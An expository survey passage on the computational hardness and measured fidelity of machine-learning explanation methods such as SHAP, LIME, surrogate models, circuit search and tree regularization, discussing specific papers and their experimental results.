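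The number of values a feature can take affects the computing time, because a computer can try them all if there are only a few. If income comes in 50 bands, running its component 50 times gives the highest, lowest and average effect. A continuous feature has too many values to try, and in the worst case the digits of a single value can encode a long string of yes-or-no answers. A neural network with one input can decode those answers and evaluate a logical formula on them. Finding the network's highest output is then as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true. Bassan and colleagues suggest sorting inputs into bands, which many users of additive models already do.

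The last question reverses the pattern. Suppose a feature adds at most one point. With whole-number points, it can affect the decision only if the other features can total exactly one point less than the threshold, and checking this is the subset-sum problem again. With smooth curves and continuous features, the other features can reach every total between their minimum and maximum, so comparing those two numbers with the threshold is enough.

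Bassan and colleagues also classify additive models built from boosted trees as hard for continuous features. This does not seem right if the trees split on thresholds, as they usually do. If the trees split on a feature n times, its range is divided into at most n + 1 intervals, and its effect is constant on each. They also list Shapley values for the numerical output of tree ensembles as #P-complete, which cannot hold for ensembles that add their trees' outputs if TreeSHAP is fast for each tree.

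### Short reasons that are usually right

Some of the computation is needed only for certainty. If an applicant has 30 yes-or-no features and five of them supposedly settle the decision, someone who can only run the model must try all 2²⁵, or 33.6 million, combinations of the other 25 to be sure. But if 300 random combinations all give the same decision, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of combinations are exceptions.

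Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) use this relaxation in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* to find short reasons for the predictions of any classifier with yes-or-no features. They call an anchor with a precision of at least 1 − ε a certificate with error ε. Allowing a small error can shorten both the reason and the computation. For some models, a single feature is a certificate with 1% error, while the only certificate without error contains every feature.

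Their algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that imitates the model, without building the rest of the tree. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, but explaining one input requires only the 20 tests on its path. At each step the algorithm picks the feature that, once fixed, makes the model's decision most stable when other features change at random.

This rule finds features that the search Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for anchors can miss. That search adds whichever feature raises precision most. Suppose the model outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features is "yes", and ignores the other 98. Fixing any single feature, relevant or not, leaves both decisions equally likely, so the search may include all 98 irrelevant features. But fixing a relevant feature roughly halves the chance that small random changes reverse the decision, so the new rule selects it.

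Blanc and colleagues prove that the running time and the length of the certificate are polynomial, and that the length does not depend on the number of features. This does not contradict the hardness results, because the algorithm may fail on a small share δ of inputs. The proof also bounds the length relative to the average length of the shortest exact certificates, not the shortest one for each input. But the polynomials are so large that, with ε and δ both at 0.1, the bounds allow certificates of more than 10⁵⁰ features, ignoring constant factors. The theorem therefore guarantees that irrelevant features do not lengthen the certificate indefinitely, but not that the certificate will be short enough to read. It also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is not true of loan applicants.

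### Circuits inside networks

Some methods explain a network's internal computation by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce a given behaviour on its own. Adolfi and colleagues show that deciding whether at most u neurons suffice to reproduce a network's output on one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Limiting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

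They propose an easier target, a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break that behaviour. If neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, the behaviour must break at some point, because the whole network reproduces it and, in the cases of interest, an empty one does not. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit left just before the break may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

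Removing unneeded parts one at a time gives a smaller circuit but can stop while unneeded parts remain. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which one part computes the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two alone breaks the circuit, so the search keeps all three parts, although removing both would leave the answer intact.

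Hadad and colleagues also measured how much computing time a guarantee adds for small image-recognition networks. Their method proves that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a continuous region around the chosen images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, finding such a circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for a method that checks only sampled inputs. The sampling method's circuits were slightly smaller, with 16 parts instead of 19, but only 46.5% of them remained accurate throughout the region.

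### Worst cases and trained models

A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast for every model of a given kind as the models grow, but a particular trained model may still be easy to explain. The proofs use models built to encode logical puzzles or exact sums, and training on loan records, for example, may never produce anything similar. If a large network computes a nearly linear function, most of the subsets in the Shapley formula are redundant.

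Adolfi and colleagues doubt that real networks are easy cases for circuit search. They argue that existing search methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary, as one would expect if real networks were hard cases. But fast methods may also produce poor results because of their own weaknesses, so this evidence is indirect.

There is direct evidence that Shapley values are much easier to compute for some trained networks than the number of feature subsets suggests. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues divides the subsets into groups, such as those with and without a certain feature, and computes an upper and a lower limit on the network's output for each group. If a group's limits coincide, the algorithm doesn't need to evaluate its subsets individually. Otherwise it splits the group again. The limits on the Shapley values therefore tighten as the algorithm runs,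 and a user can stop it once they are close enough together.

The algorithm found the exact Shapley values for one image of a handwritten digit, divided into 64 patches, in 34 seconds. There are 2⁶⁴ subsets of the patches, but the network's output was the same for many of them. A tabular dataset with 25 features took over five minutes, although it has far fewer subsets. On another with 60 features, the algorithm came within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but ran out of time or memory before it could get within 1%. It could not compute tight limits on three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

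## Experiments that vary the model's complexity

Most of the proofs either concern the hardest models of a given kind or establish that there is an error but not how large it is. Experiments can measure the error for particular models and test whether it grows with the model's complexity. The main experiments in this section vary three kinds of complexity: the strength of interactions (together with the number of features), the number of layers in a network, and description length, measured as the size of a formula.

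### Formulas with known contributions

In an early controlled test, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) used 2,000 randomly generated formulas as target models. Each formula is a sum of terms such as x₁, e^(x₄) or x₄/x₁, and the value of each term is its true contribution to the output. A longer account by Carmichael and Scheirer, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), reports that the formulas had 2 to 1,024 features, of which up to 95% had no effect, and interactions of two or three features.

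The experiments covered LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots (PDP), MAPLE and SHAPR. PDP shows the model's average output as one feature varies. MAPLE fits a linear model to the cases that a random forest treats as similar to x. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that averages only over values compatible with the known features.

The value of a term like x₄/x₁ is known, but there is no single correct way to divide it between the two features. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Each feature gets 1/2 if the reference is (0, 0), but x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1 if the reference is (1, 0), because only x₂ differs from that reference. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of test models with known answers, defines a feature's contribution in some of its models as the change in output from resetting that feature to zero. By that rule, x₁ and x₂ would each contribute 1 to an output of 1,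 so no explanation whose values sum to the output could match both values.

Carmichael and Scheirer avoid the choice by comparing groups of features. Terms that share a feature go into the same group. For x₁² + 3x₂x₃, they compare the explainer's number for x₁ with x₁², and the sum of its numbers for x₂ and x₃ with 3x₂x₃. This gives a list of true totals and a list of explained totals. The cosine distance between the lists is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them as vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Only the proportions of the totals affect this distance, so true totals of 4 and 2 are at distance 0.2 from explained totals of 2 and 4, but at distance 0 from explained totals of 2 and 1. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also measured the straight-line distance.

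Errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP came closest to the true contributions.

The averages make LIME look better than it is, because they include only the 39% of formulas it could explain. SHAP explained 91%, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80% and SHAPR 40%. LIME often failed because its perturbed copies fell outside the formula's domain, as when a logarithm receives a negative number. With many features, it succeeded only on the simpler formulas, so its average error appeared to fall as the number of features rose.

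SHAP's errors in this test must come from estimation rather than the limits of additive explanations, because exact Shapley values would get a perfect score on every formula. The groups have no features in common, so the exact values within a group always sum to the group's output minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. For example, the earlier model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂ has Shapley values of 4 and 3 at (1, 1). Both features are in one group, so the test compares 7 with 7 and records no error, although the explanation hides the interaction. The SHAP software introduces errors by sampling sets of features and summarising the background data. These errors show that interactions make Shapley values harder to estimate, which is a different problem from the one in the proofs.

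The scoring also helps SHAP by correcting for constants. For LIME and MAPLE, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. If the term is e^x and x is −0.5, the true contribution is 0.61, but the slope times the value is −0.30, which has the wrong sign even though the slope is correct. SHAP avoids this mismatch because the scoring gives it the true average of each group. This correction probably explains some of SHAP's lead over the other methods.

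But LIME can also do badly on a simple model. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) compares explanations of a logistic regression on medical text with the words that actually contributed most to the model's output. SHAP's list matched these words almost exactly, while LIME's included only two of them.

### Models trained on real data

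Carmichael and Scheirer then trained models on real data, keeping the additive structure so that they could still read off the true contributions. One kind was a generalized additive model, which adds up smooth curves. The other was a neural network made of separate small networks, one per term, whose outputs are added together. The cosine distances were:

| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
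|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive model | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), additive model | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Home-equity credit (FICO), additive model | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
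| Home-equity credit (FICO), neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that the explainers had larger errors on the additive models than on the neural networks, although one might expect neural networks to be harder to explain. This holds for PDP, LIME and MAPLE on all three datasets, but not for SHAPR on the house prices. SHAP had almost no error on either kind of model.

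Interactions cannot explain the difference, because both models of a dataset had terms with the same features. The constants may explain part of it. Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another changes the "true" contributions but not the model's output, and the two kinds of training may distribute such constants differently. Carmichael and Scheirer noticed that some explained curves had the right shape but were too high or too low.

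Other errors were more serious. The network that predicted Boston house prices used a feature derived from the share of Black residents in each town. SHAP recovered the feature's effect fairly well, but LIME recovered only its average contribution. MAPLE did not detect the effect, so a person using it to check the model for discrimination would have missed the problem.

These models were the ground truth, so it did not matter how well they fitted the data. Other tests train a model on data from a known formula and then compare the explanation with the formula, which mixes the explainer's errors with the model's. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates the two kinds of error by explaining both the formula and models fitted to noisy samples from it. If an interaction appears only in the explanation of the fitted model, the model may have learned an interaction that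 is not in the formula.

### Deeper networks

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos vary the size of the target model by adding hidden layers to a neural network. They explain each network with three versions of LIME that differ only in the surrogate, which is a linear model, a decision tree or a neural decision tree. A neural decision tree is built from an ordinary tree by replacing each yes-or-no split with a gradual one. Further training then adjusts the splits and leaf values to match the target network more closely.

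Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report that the fidelity of the linear surrogates fell most steeply as the networks got deeper. With three or more hidden layers, the linear surrogates' R² often dropped below 0.2 and sometimes approached zero. The ordinary trees stopped improving or got worse at two to three layers, while the neural trees kept a much higher R² throughout.

Their main experiment does not fit this pattern well. It uses a network with four hidden layers for all eight datasets, so one would expect several linear surrogates to score below 0.2, but none does:

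| Dataset | Features | Linear | Tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 64 | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 4 | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Ames Housing | 80 | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |

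The linear surrogate's R² ranges from 0.243 to 0.886, even though the networks have the same depth. The number of features doesn't explain this range, since the linear surrogate fits well on Ames Housing, which has 80 features, and poorly on California Housing, which has 8. The network's size seems to matter less than what it has learned from the data.

The best form of surrogate also depends on the dataset. On California Housing, both trees are far better than the linear model. On Diabetes, the linear model is much better than the ordinary tree and nearly as good as the neural tree, and on Ames Housing it is better than both. When a network learns a nearly linear function, a linear model can describe it easily, but a tree needs many splits.

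The sweep is hard to interpret because adding layers can change the learned function in several ways at once. A deeper network may be rougher near the explained inputs or have stronger interactions, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure neither. A low R² also does not necessarily mean a large error, as in the parabola example.

Experiments that vary the depth of image classifiers usually do not measure fidelity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares heat maps from networks of different depths with masks that mark the relevant part of each image. A heat map can miss the mask because the explanation is wrong or because the network relies on the background, so a poor match does not show that the explanation is unfaithful.

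### Reading the better surrogate

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a neural tree remains readable because one can trace the path from its root to a leaf. They did not test this on readers, and the gradual splits make it doubtful. An ordinary tree sends an input entirely to one side of a split, even when the feature is just above its threshold. In a neural tree with their starting settings, a feature 0.1 above its threshold gives a signal of about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the input goes partly to both sides. After several such splits, the output is a blend of many leaves. Training can sharpen the splits but is not guaranteed to.

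A reader may also see only a summary of the neural tree. To measure the stability of explanations, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos represent each one as a list with one number per feature. In their mathematical analysis, this list is the gradient of the surrogate. The R² of 0.960 on California Housing is for the whole neural tree. A reader who sees only the list of slopes has a linear description again, and its fidelity could be much lower.

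The neural trees were also less stable on some datasets. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the random perturbations for the Digits data, the average similarity between explanations of the same input was 0.816 for the neural trees and 0.980 for the linear surrogate. They suggest that a more flexible surrogate picks up subtle patterns in each sample. Some of those patterns could be due to chance, and a person who receives two different explanations cannot tell which parts to trust.

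### Longer formulas and more detailed explanations

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, set a limit on the error and ask how detailed an explanation must be to stay within that limit. Their target models are formulas found by symbolic regression, which searches for an equation that fits the data. They measure a formula's size by its number of nodes, counting each variable, constant and operation, so x₁·x₂ has three.

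One copy of a language model, Llama 3 8B, explains the formula in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the formula from the explanation. The explanation passes if, on each of 200 test inputs, the outputs of the two formulas differ by at most 2% of the standard deviation of the data's target values. If it fails, the first copy writes a more detailed explanation. The explanations have five levels of detail, from a general trend to a full account of every term.

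Of 250 runs, 84% eventually produced an explanation that passed, and 57% did so by the second-lowest level of detail. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so formula size accounts for about 8% of the variation in the level needed. On four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between different formulas.

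This is weak evidence that description length hardly matters. The formulas had only 3 to 17 nodes, and noise from the language model lowers the correlation. Runs that failed at every level are left out because they have no level to report, which lowers the correlation further if most of them had hard formulas. The dataset with the largest formulas, at 12 to 17 nodes, had the lowest pass rate, 62%, while the formula x₁·x₂ passed every time.

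The levels may also be a poor measure of how much an explanation contains. At the second-lowest level, the instructions ask only for the terms and the direction of their effects. That isn't enough to reconstruct the coefficients of a linear formula to within 2%, so successful explanations of such formulas probably included the numbers anyway. The copy that reconstructs the formula also gets a second attempt, with information about the size of its first error.

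An explanation could pass even when the formula was a poor model of the data. On one dataset, the formulas had an R² of only 0.12 to 0.30, but 90% of the runs passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this desirable because an explanation should describe what the model computes, even if the model fits the data poorly.

### Close to the model but no more accurate than a line

Conversely, a surrogate can match an accurate model closely without capturing what makes it accurate. Because a linear surrogate is itself a linear model, it cannot predict the real outcomes in the data used to fit it better than the best linear model fitted directly to those outcomes, however closely it matches the network. The surrogate must therefore leave out whatever makes the network more accurate than the best linear model.

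*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The network predicted the costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression. The surrogate matched the network's outputs closely, with an R² of 0.92, but its R² on the actual costs was only 0.67, so it was less accurate than the regression.

The surrogate's shortfall of 0.11 is suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same data, this gap would mean about 85% of the network's squared error was a linear function of the features. Adding a linear correction to the network would then raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, and ordinary training should already have achieved most of that improvement. Part of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh trained the models or split the data. But even a perfectly fitted linear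 surrogate could not have exceeded about 0.78.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and then tested it on the rest. The linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 on both middle and high incomes. The network's typical error was lower than the surrogate's for middle incomes (0.52 against 0.72) but higher for high incomes (0.93 against 0.84). A user who took high fidelity as a sign that the network was reliable on new cases would have had no warning that it was less accurate than its surrogate on high incomes.

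### Error near the explained input

A surrogate's error at the input it is supposed to explain can be larger than its average error. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking half-circles of points. He chose 50 inputs on the decision boundary, where the network gives each class a probability of about 50%. For each input, he made perturbed copies by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1. He then fitted a simple logistic model to the network's decisions on 3,000 of these copies and tested it on another 4,500.

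| Distance from the explained input | Share of test copies | Mean squared difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 |

The error close to the input was twice the overall average. At the input itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average, so it might give 69% where the network gives 50%. Burger also calculated a score like R², which was 0.74 over all copies but only 0.26 over those within a distance of 0.3 from the input.

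This result partly reflects the set-up. The network's output changes quickly at the boundary, but far from it the network predicts one class with near certainty, which is easy to match. Inputs well inside one class might show the opposite pattern. The noise was also very wide relative to the half-circles, which have a radius of 1, so the "neighbourhood" covers most of the data.

The problem can be much worse with more features, because random noise rarely leaves all of them nearly unchanged. With two features, about 4% of the copies fall within a distance of 0.3 of the input, but with ten features and the same noise, only one or two in a billion do. The overall score then provides almost no information about the input's immediate surroundings.

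### Different samples, different scores

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, varied the width of the neighbourhood for three kinds of target model on five datasets. The table gives the typical error of LIME's surrogate on the Wine data, measured as the root mean squared difference in probability:

| Width of the neighbourhood | Naive Bayes | Random forest | Neural network |
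|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| 1.0 | 0.258 | 0.156 | 0.262 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.652 | 0.376 | 0.499 |
| 4.0 | 0.848 | 0.545 | 0.811 |

Naive Bayes fits one bell curve per feature and class, so about 80 numbers describe it here, while the random forest consists of 200 trees. Naive Bayes is the easiest model to explain in the narrowest neighbourhood, as its short description might suggest, but the hardest in the two widest. Any ranking of these models by how well LIME can explain them therefore depends on the chosen width. The ranking may also partly reflect how much each model's probabilities vary, because the error used here, unlike R², is not divided by the variation in the output.

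Widening the neighbourhood does not always increase the error. For naive Bayes on a dataset of liver patients, LIME's error rose from 0.047 to 0.449 as the width went from 0.1 to 0.3, then fell to 0.023 at the largest width. This is probably because the model gives nearly the same confident answer to almost all distant inputs, so a constant approximates its output well across most of a wide neighbourhood.

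Some of LIME's errors are too large to be explained by the complexity of the target model. A surrogate that always predicts 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5, so an error of 0.811 means that LIME did worse than a constant. Shrestha and colleagues also tested LEMON, which fits a linear surrogate too but samples directly from the neighbourhood instead of sampling more widely and reweighting. This reduced the error from 0.811 to 0.339. Their own method samples as LEMON does but replaces the linear surrogate with a nonlinear one, which reduced the error to 0.203. Better sampling thus removed more of the error than a more flexible surrogate did. Averaged over all their tests, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and the new method's was 32% lower than LEMON's.

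Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also compared their neural trees with GLIME, another linear method that changes the sampling. GLIME reached an R² of 0.825 on Breast Cancer and 0.913 on Ames Housing, compared with 0.785 and 0.713 for the neural trees. A low score for standard LIME is therefore weak evidence that no linear explanation would fit the model well.

All these experiments are small. The real tabular datasets have at most 80 features, Carmichael and Scheirer's shrunken images of digits have 120 pixels, and the networks have at most a few hundred thousand weights. Only some of the random formulas have more features, up to 1,024. On such tasks, researchers can run a model thousands of times for each explanation, and each feature has a clear meaning. It is uncertain whether the same patterns hold for a model that processes long documents.

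Even on these small tasks, the perturbed copies can contain impossible values. Burger added noise to five numerical features from US census records, including capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint, usually because a gain or a loss became negative. Most people have neither, so random noise makes each one negative half the time. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. With a different set of six features, LIME's own sampling broke such constraints in only 0.2% of copies.

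A fidelity score may also stay the same while the explanation changes. For 250 people in the census data, Burger fitted linear surrogates to a random forest's predictions, using samples of similar people. He then shuffled each feature's values among those similar people, which breaks the links between features. The mean squared error on nearby real cases rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, but the feature with the largest coefficient changed for 20% of the 250 people. Drawing a new sample in the original way changed it for 8%. A bank that used the largest coefficient as the main reason for a refusal could therefore give some applicants a different reason after a rerun, even if measured fidelity stayed the same.

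## Experiments that simplify the model instead of the explanation

When a simple surrogate fits a model badly, one can simplify the model instead of changing the surrogate. Researchers have reduced different kinds of complexity by training smoother image classifiers, choosing tabular models with weaker interactions, and building language models with most connections missing, which shortens their description length. All of these changes can reduce accuracy or increase computing time.

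### Smoother image classifiers

A common way to explain an image classifier is to compute the slope of its output with respect to each pixel and show the slopes as a map. These maps are usually grainy because neighbouring pixels get very different values. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that much of the grain comes from the network itself rather than from noise added by the method.

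They suspect the ReLU, a function that many image networks apply in every layer. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient of a network with thousands of ReLUs therefore jumps at many places in the input space. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with

(1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

which rounds off the corner. The larger β is, the sharper the bend and the closer the function comes to the ReLU.

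The expected frequency measures how fine-grained a map is. Any map is a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. The expected frequency is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their power.

Computing the explanation gap requires the smoother model that an explanation implicitly describes. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, that model is the network's average output over those copies. For many other methods, the smoother model is not available. As a proxy for the gap, Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore use the difference in expected frequency between the explanation and the raw gradient, which has no gap by definition.

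The table gives their results for a small network trained on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. All values are multiplied by 10⁴. Grad-CAM is a popular method that builds a coarse map from one of the network's later layers.

| Explanation | Expected frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Expected frequency, smooth | Gap, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
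| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM remove about a quarter of the grain by describing a smoother model than the one that makes the predictions. The raw gradient of the smooth network is less grainy than either of these maps and describes the same model that makes the predictions, with little grain left for SmoothGrad to remove.

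The proxy compares only how grainy two maps are, which is a serious weakness because readers use these maps mainly to see which part of the image mattered. A map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency, so the proxy for the gap between them is zero even if one highlights the dog and the other the empty lawn. Mehrpanah and colleagues, however, consider it an advantage that shifting or rotating a map does not affect the measure.

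A smooth model can also produce a grainy map. A linear classifier with weights of +1 and −1 on alternate pixels has an extremely grainy map, but its gradient is the same for every image, so SmoothGrad would return the same map. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect grain to sharp changes in the network's output through a theorem about data in which neighbouring features are highly correlated, as in photographs. The fall in SmoothGrad's gap from 0.104 to 0.005 is more direct evidence that the smooth network is less rough, because averaging over similar images changes a map only if the gradient differs between them. But it does not establish a limit on how fast the gradient can change, which the theorems on smooth functions require.

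The table doesn't show how much accuracy a fully trained network would lose by being smooth, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once a network reached 60% accuracy on Imagenette, which is low for ten classes. They did this to compare equally accurate networks. When they trained for about 200 passes through the data instead, the smoother networks ended up less accurate than the ReLU network, and the relation between smoothness and grain became less clear.

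The number of layers had little effect on the grain. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals between layers, increased it considerably. As in the experiments with LIME, the number of layers is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested large pretrained networks. For ResNet50, the proxy gap is 0.130 for Grad-CAM and 0.017 for SmoothGrad. They list Grad-CAM's expected frequency as 1.133, but this is probably a misprint for 0.133, because the raw gradient's value is 0.263 and the gap is 0.130.

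The smooth activation did not help in a vision transformer, a different type of image network. The expected frequency of the raw gradient was 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with the smoother GELU. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that their theory may not describe this type of network well.

### Three measures for tabular models

For models of tabular data, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose three measures of complexity that require only the model's outputs:

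- The number of features used. For each feature, one replaces its value in a sample of cases with values from other cases. If any prediction changes, the model uses the feature.
- Interaction strength, the share of the variance in the model's predictions that a sum of single-feature effects misses.
- Main effect complexity, the average number of parameters needed to describe each single-feature effect with straight segments. The segments must capture 95% of the variance of the curve, and important features count for more in the average.

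A straight line has a main effect complexity of 1. A parabola centred on zero needs three lines, because one captures none of the variance and two capture only about 94%.

Interactions between features make the usual plots of a feature's average effect less reliable. Molnar and colleagues simulated 500 cases with four features and fitted three models, with interactions ranging from none to strong. The stronger the interactions, the less the average curve resembled the curves for individual cases. A feature can raise the prediction on average while lowering it for some people.

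These measures can also guide the choice of a model. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, while keeping both the error and the three complexity measures low. The search returned 27 models with different compromises, including these four:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
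|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth up to 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Boosted trees, depth up to 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |

On this task, the most accurate model is also the hardest to describe with an additive explanation, which would miss 64% of the variance in its predictions. The support vector machine is nearly linear, so an additive explanation describes it almost perfectly, but its error is 41% higher. The shallower boosted trees lie in between on both counts.

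The measures ignore some kinds of simplicity. Molnar and colleagues point out that a short decision tree can have strong interactions and complicated main effects, even though it is easy to read. Conversely, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) warns that a model can do well on such measures and still be complex. The paper also considers whether each effect always goes in the same direction. If a model has few features, no interactions and only rising effects, much of its behaviour can be summarised by saying that increasing any feature increases the prediction.

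### How much accuracy simple models lose

The price of simplicity varies widely between datasets. Molnar and colleagues trained several kinds of model on four of them. The table shows how far each model's mean squared error was above that of the best model in the comparison:

| Data | Linear regression | Additive model with curves | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
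| Abalone | 7% | 15% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Bike rentals | 48% | 27% | 118% | 0% | 13% |
| Boston house prices | 77% | 34% | 80% | 4% | 0% |
| Superconductivity | 102% | 115% | 94% | 53% | 0% |

A linear regression does almost as well as the best model on the abalone data, but on the superconductivity data every simple model has about twice the error of the random forest. Decision trees, though easy to read, are the least accurate models on three of the four datasets.

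Part of the loss may come from how the simple models were fitted. The additive model with curves can represent any straight line, yet it did worse than linear regression on two datasets. On the superconductivity dataset, it used only 14 of the 81 features. A better-fitted additive model might narrow the gap to the random forest.

Weak interactions can matter for accuracy. On the bike data, the support vector machine has an interaction strength of 0.04, but its squared error is 21% lower than the additive model's. For example, if the outcomes have a variance of 100 and an accurate model has a squared error of 10, its predictions have a variance of about 90. Interactions that account for 4% of that variance contribute 3.6. If they reflect real patterns, leaving them out raises the error by 36%, from 10 to 13.6. An additive explanation of this model would have an R² of 0.96 but omit much of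 what makes the model more accurate than an additive one.

A simpler model is sometimes as accurate as a more complex one. On the abalone data, the random forest and the support vector machine are equally accurate, but the support vector machine has a lower interaction strength (0.12 versus 0.30) and its main effects are straight lines. Someone who plans to explain the predictions has good reason to choose the support vector machine.

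These datasets are small, with 506 to 4,177 cases. The comparison dates from 2019, so newer methods of either kind could change the gaps. On accuracy alone, computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using interpretable models in important decisions is much stronger for data like the abalone set than for data like the superconductivity set.

### Training a network to suit its explanation

Researchers can train a network so that a simple explanation fits it, instead of choosing among finished models. Wu, Hughes and colleagues did this with decision trees in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). They fitted a tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions and measured the average number of tests the tree applied to each case. They trained the network to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to this number.

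Ordinary training requires information about how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, which fitting a tree doesn't provide. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small second network that takes the main network's weights and estimates the number of questions. On speech data, the method took about 4% more time per pass through the data than a standard penalty on large weights, because the second network needed retraining only once every 25 passes.

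The main tests used medical records, including hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Among networks that trees with 2 to 10 questions could approximate, those trained with the new penalty had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with standard penalties. This compares equally simple networks, so it doesn't show whether the penalty lowers accuracy relative to an unrestricted network.

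On the medical tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. These figures may be less impressive than they look, because they don't correct for agreement by chance. If a network predicts death for 7% of patients, an explanation that always predicts survival agrees with it 93% of the time.

The remaining disagreement can also mislead an expert who examines the tree. A specialist in sepsis noticed that one tree predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But in-hospital mortality was the outcome with the lowest agreement, 81%, so the odd branches may have been the tree's errors rather than something the network had learned.

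If no single small tree fits well, one can use several. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) extended the penalty to use a separate tree for each predefined group of cases. This makes the total explanation longer, but each case still needs only one tree.

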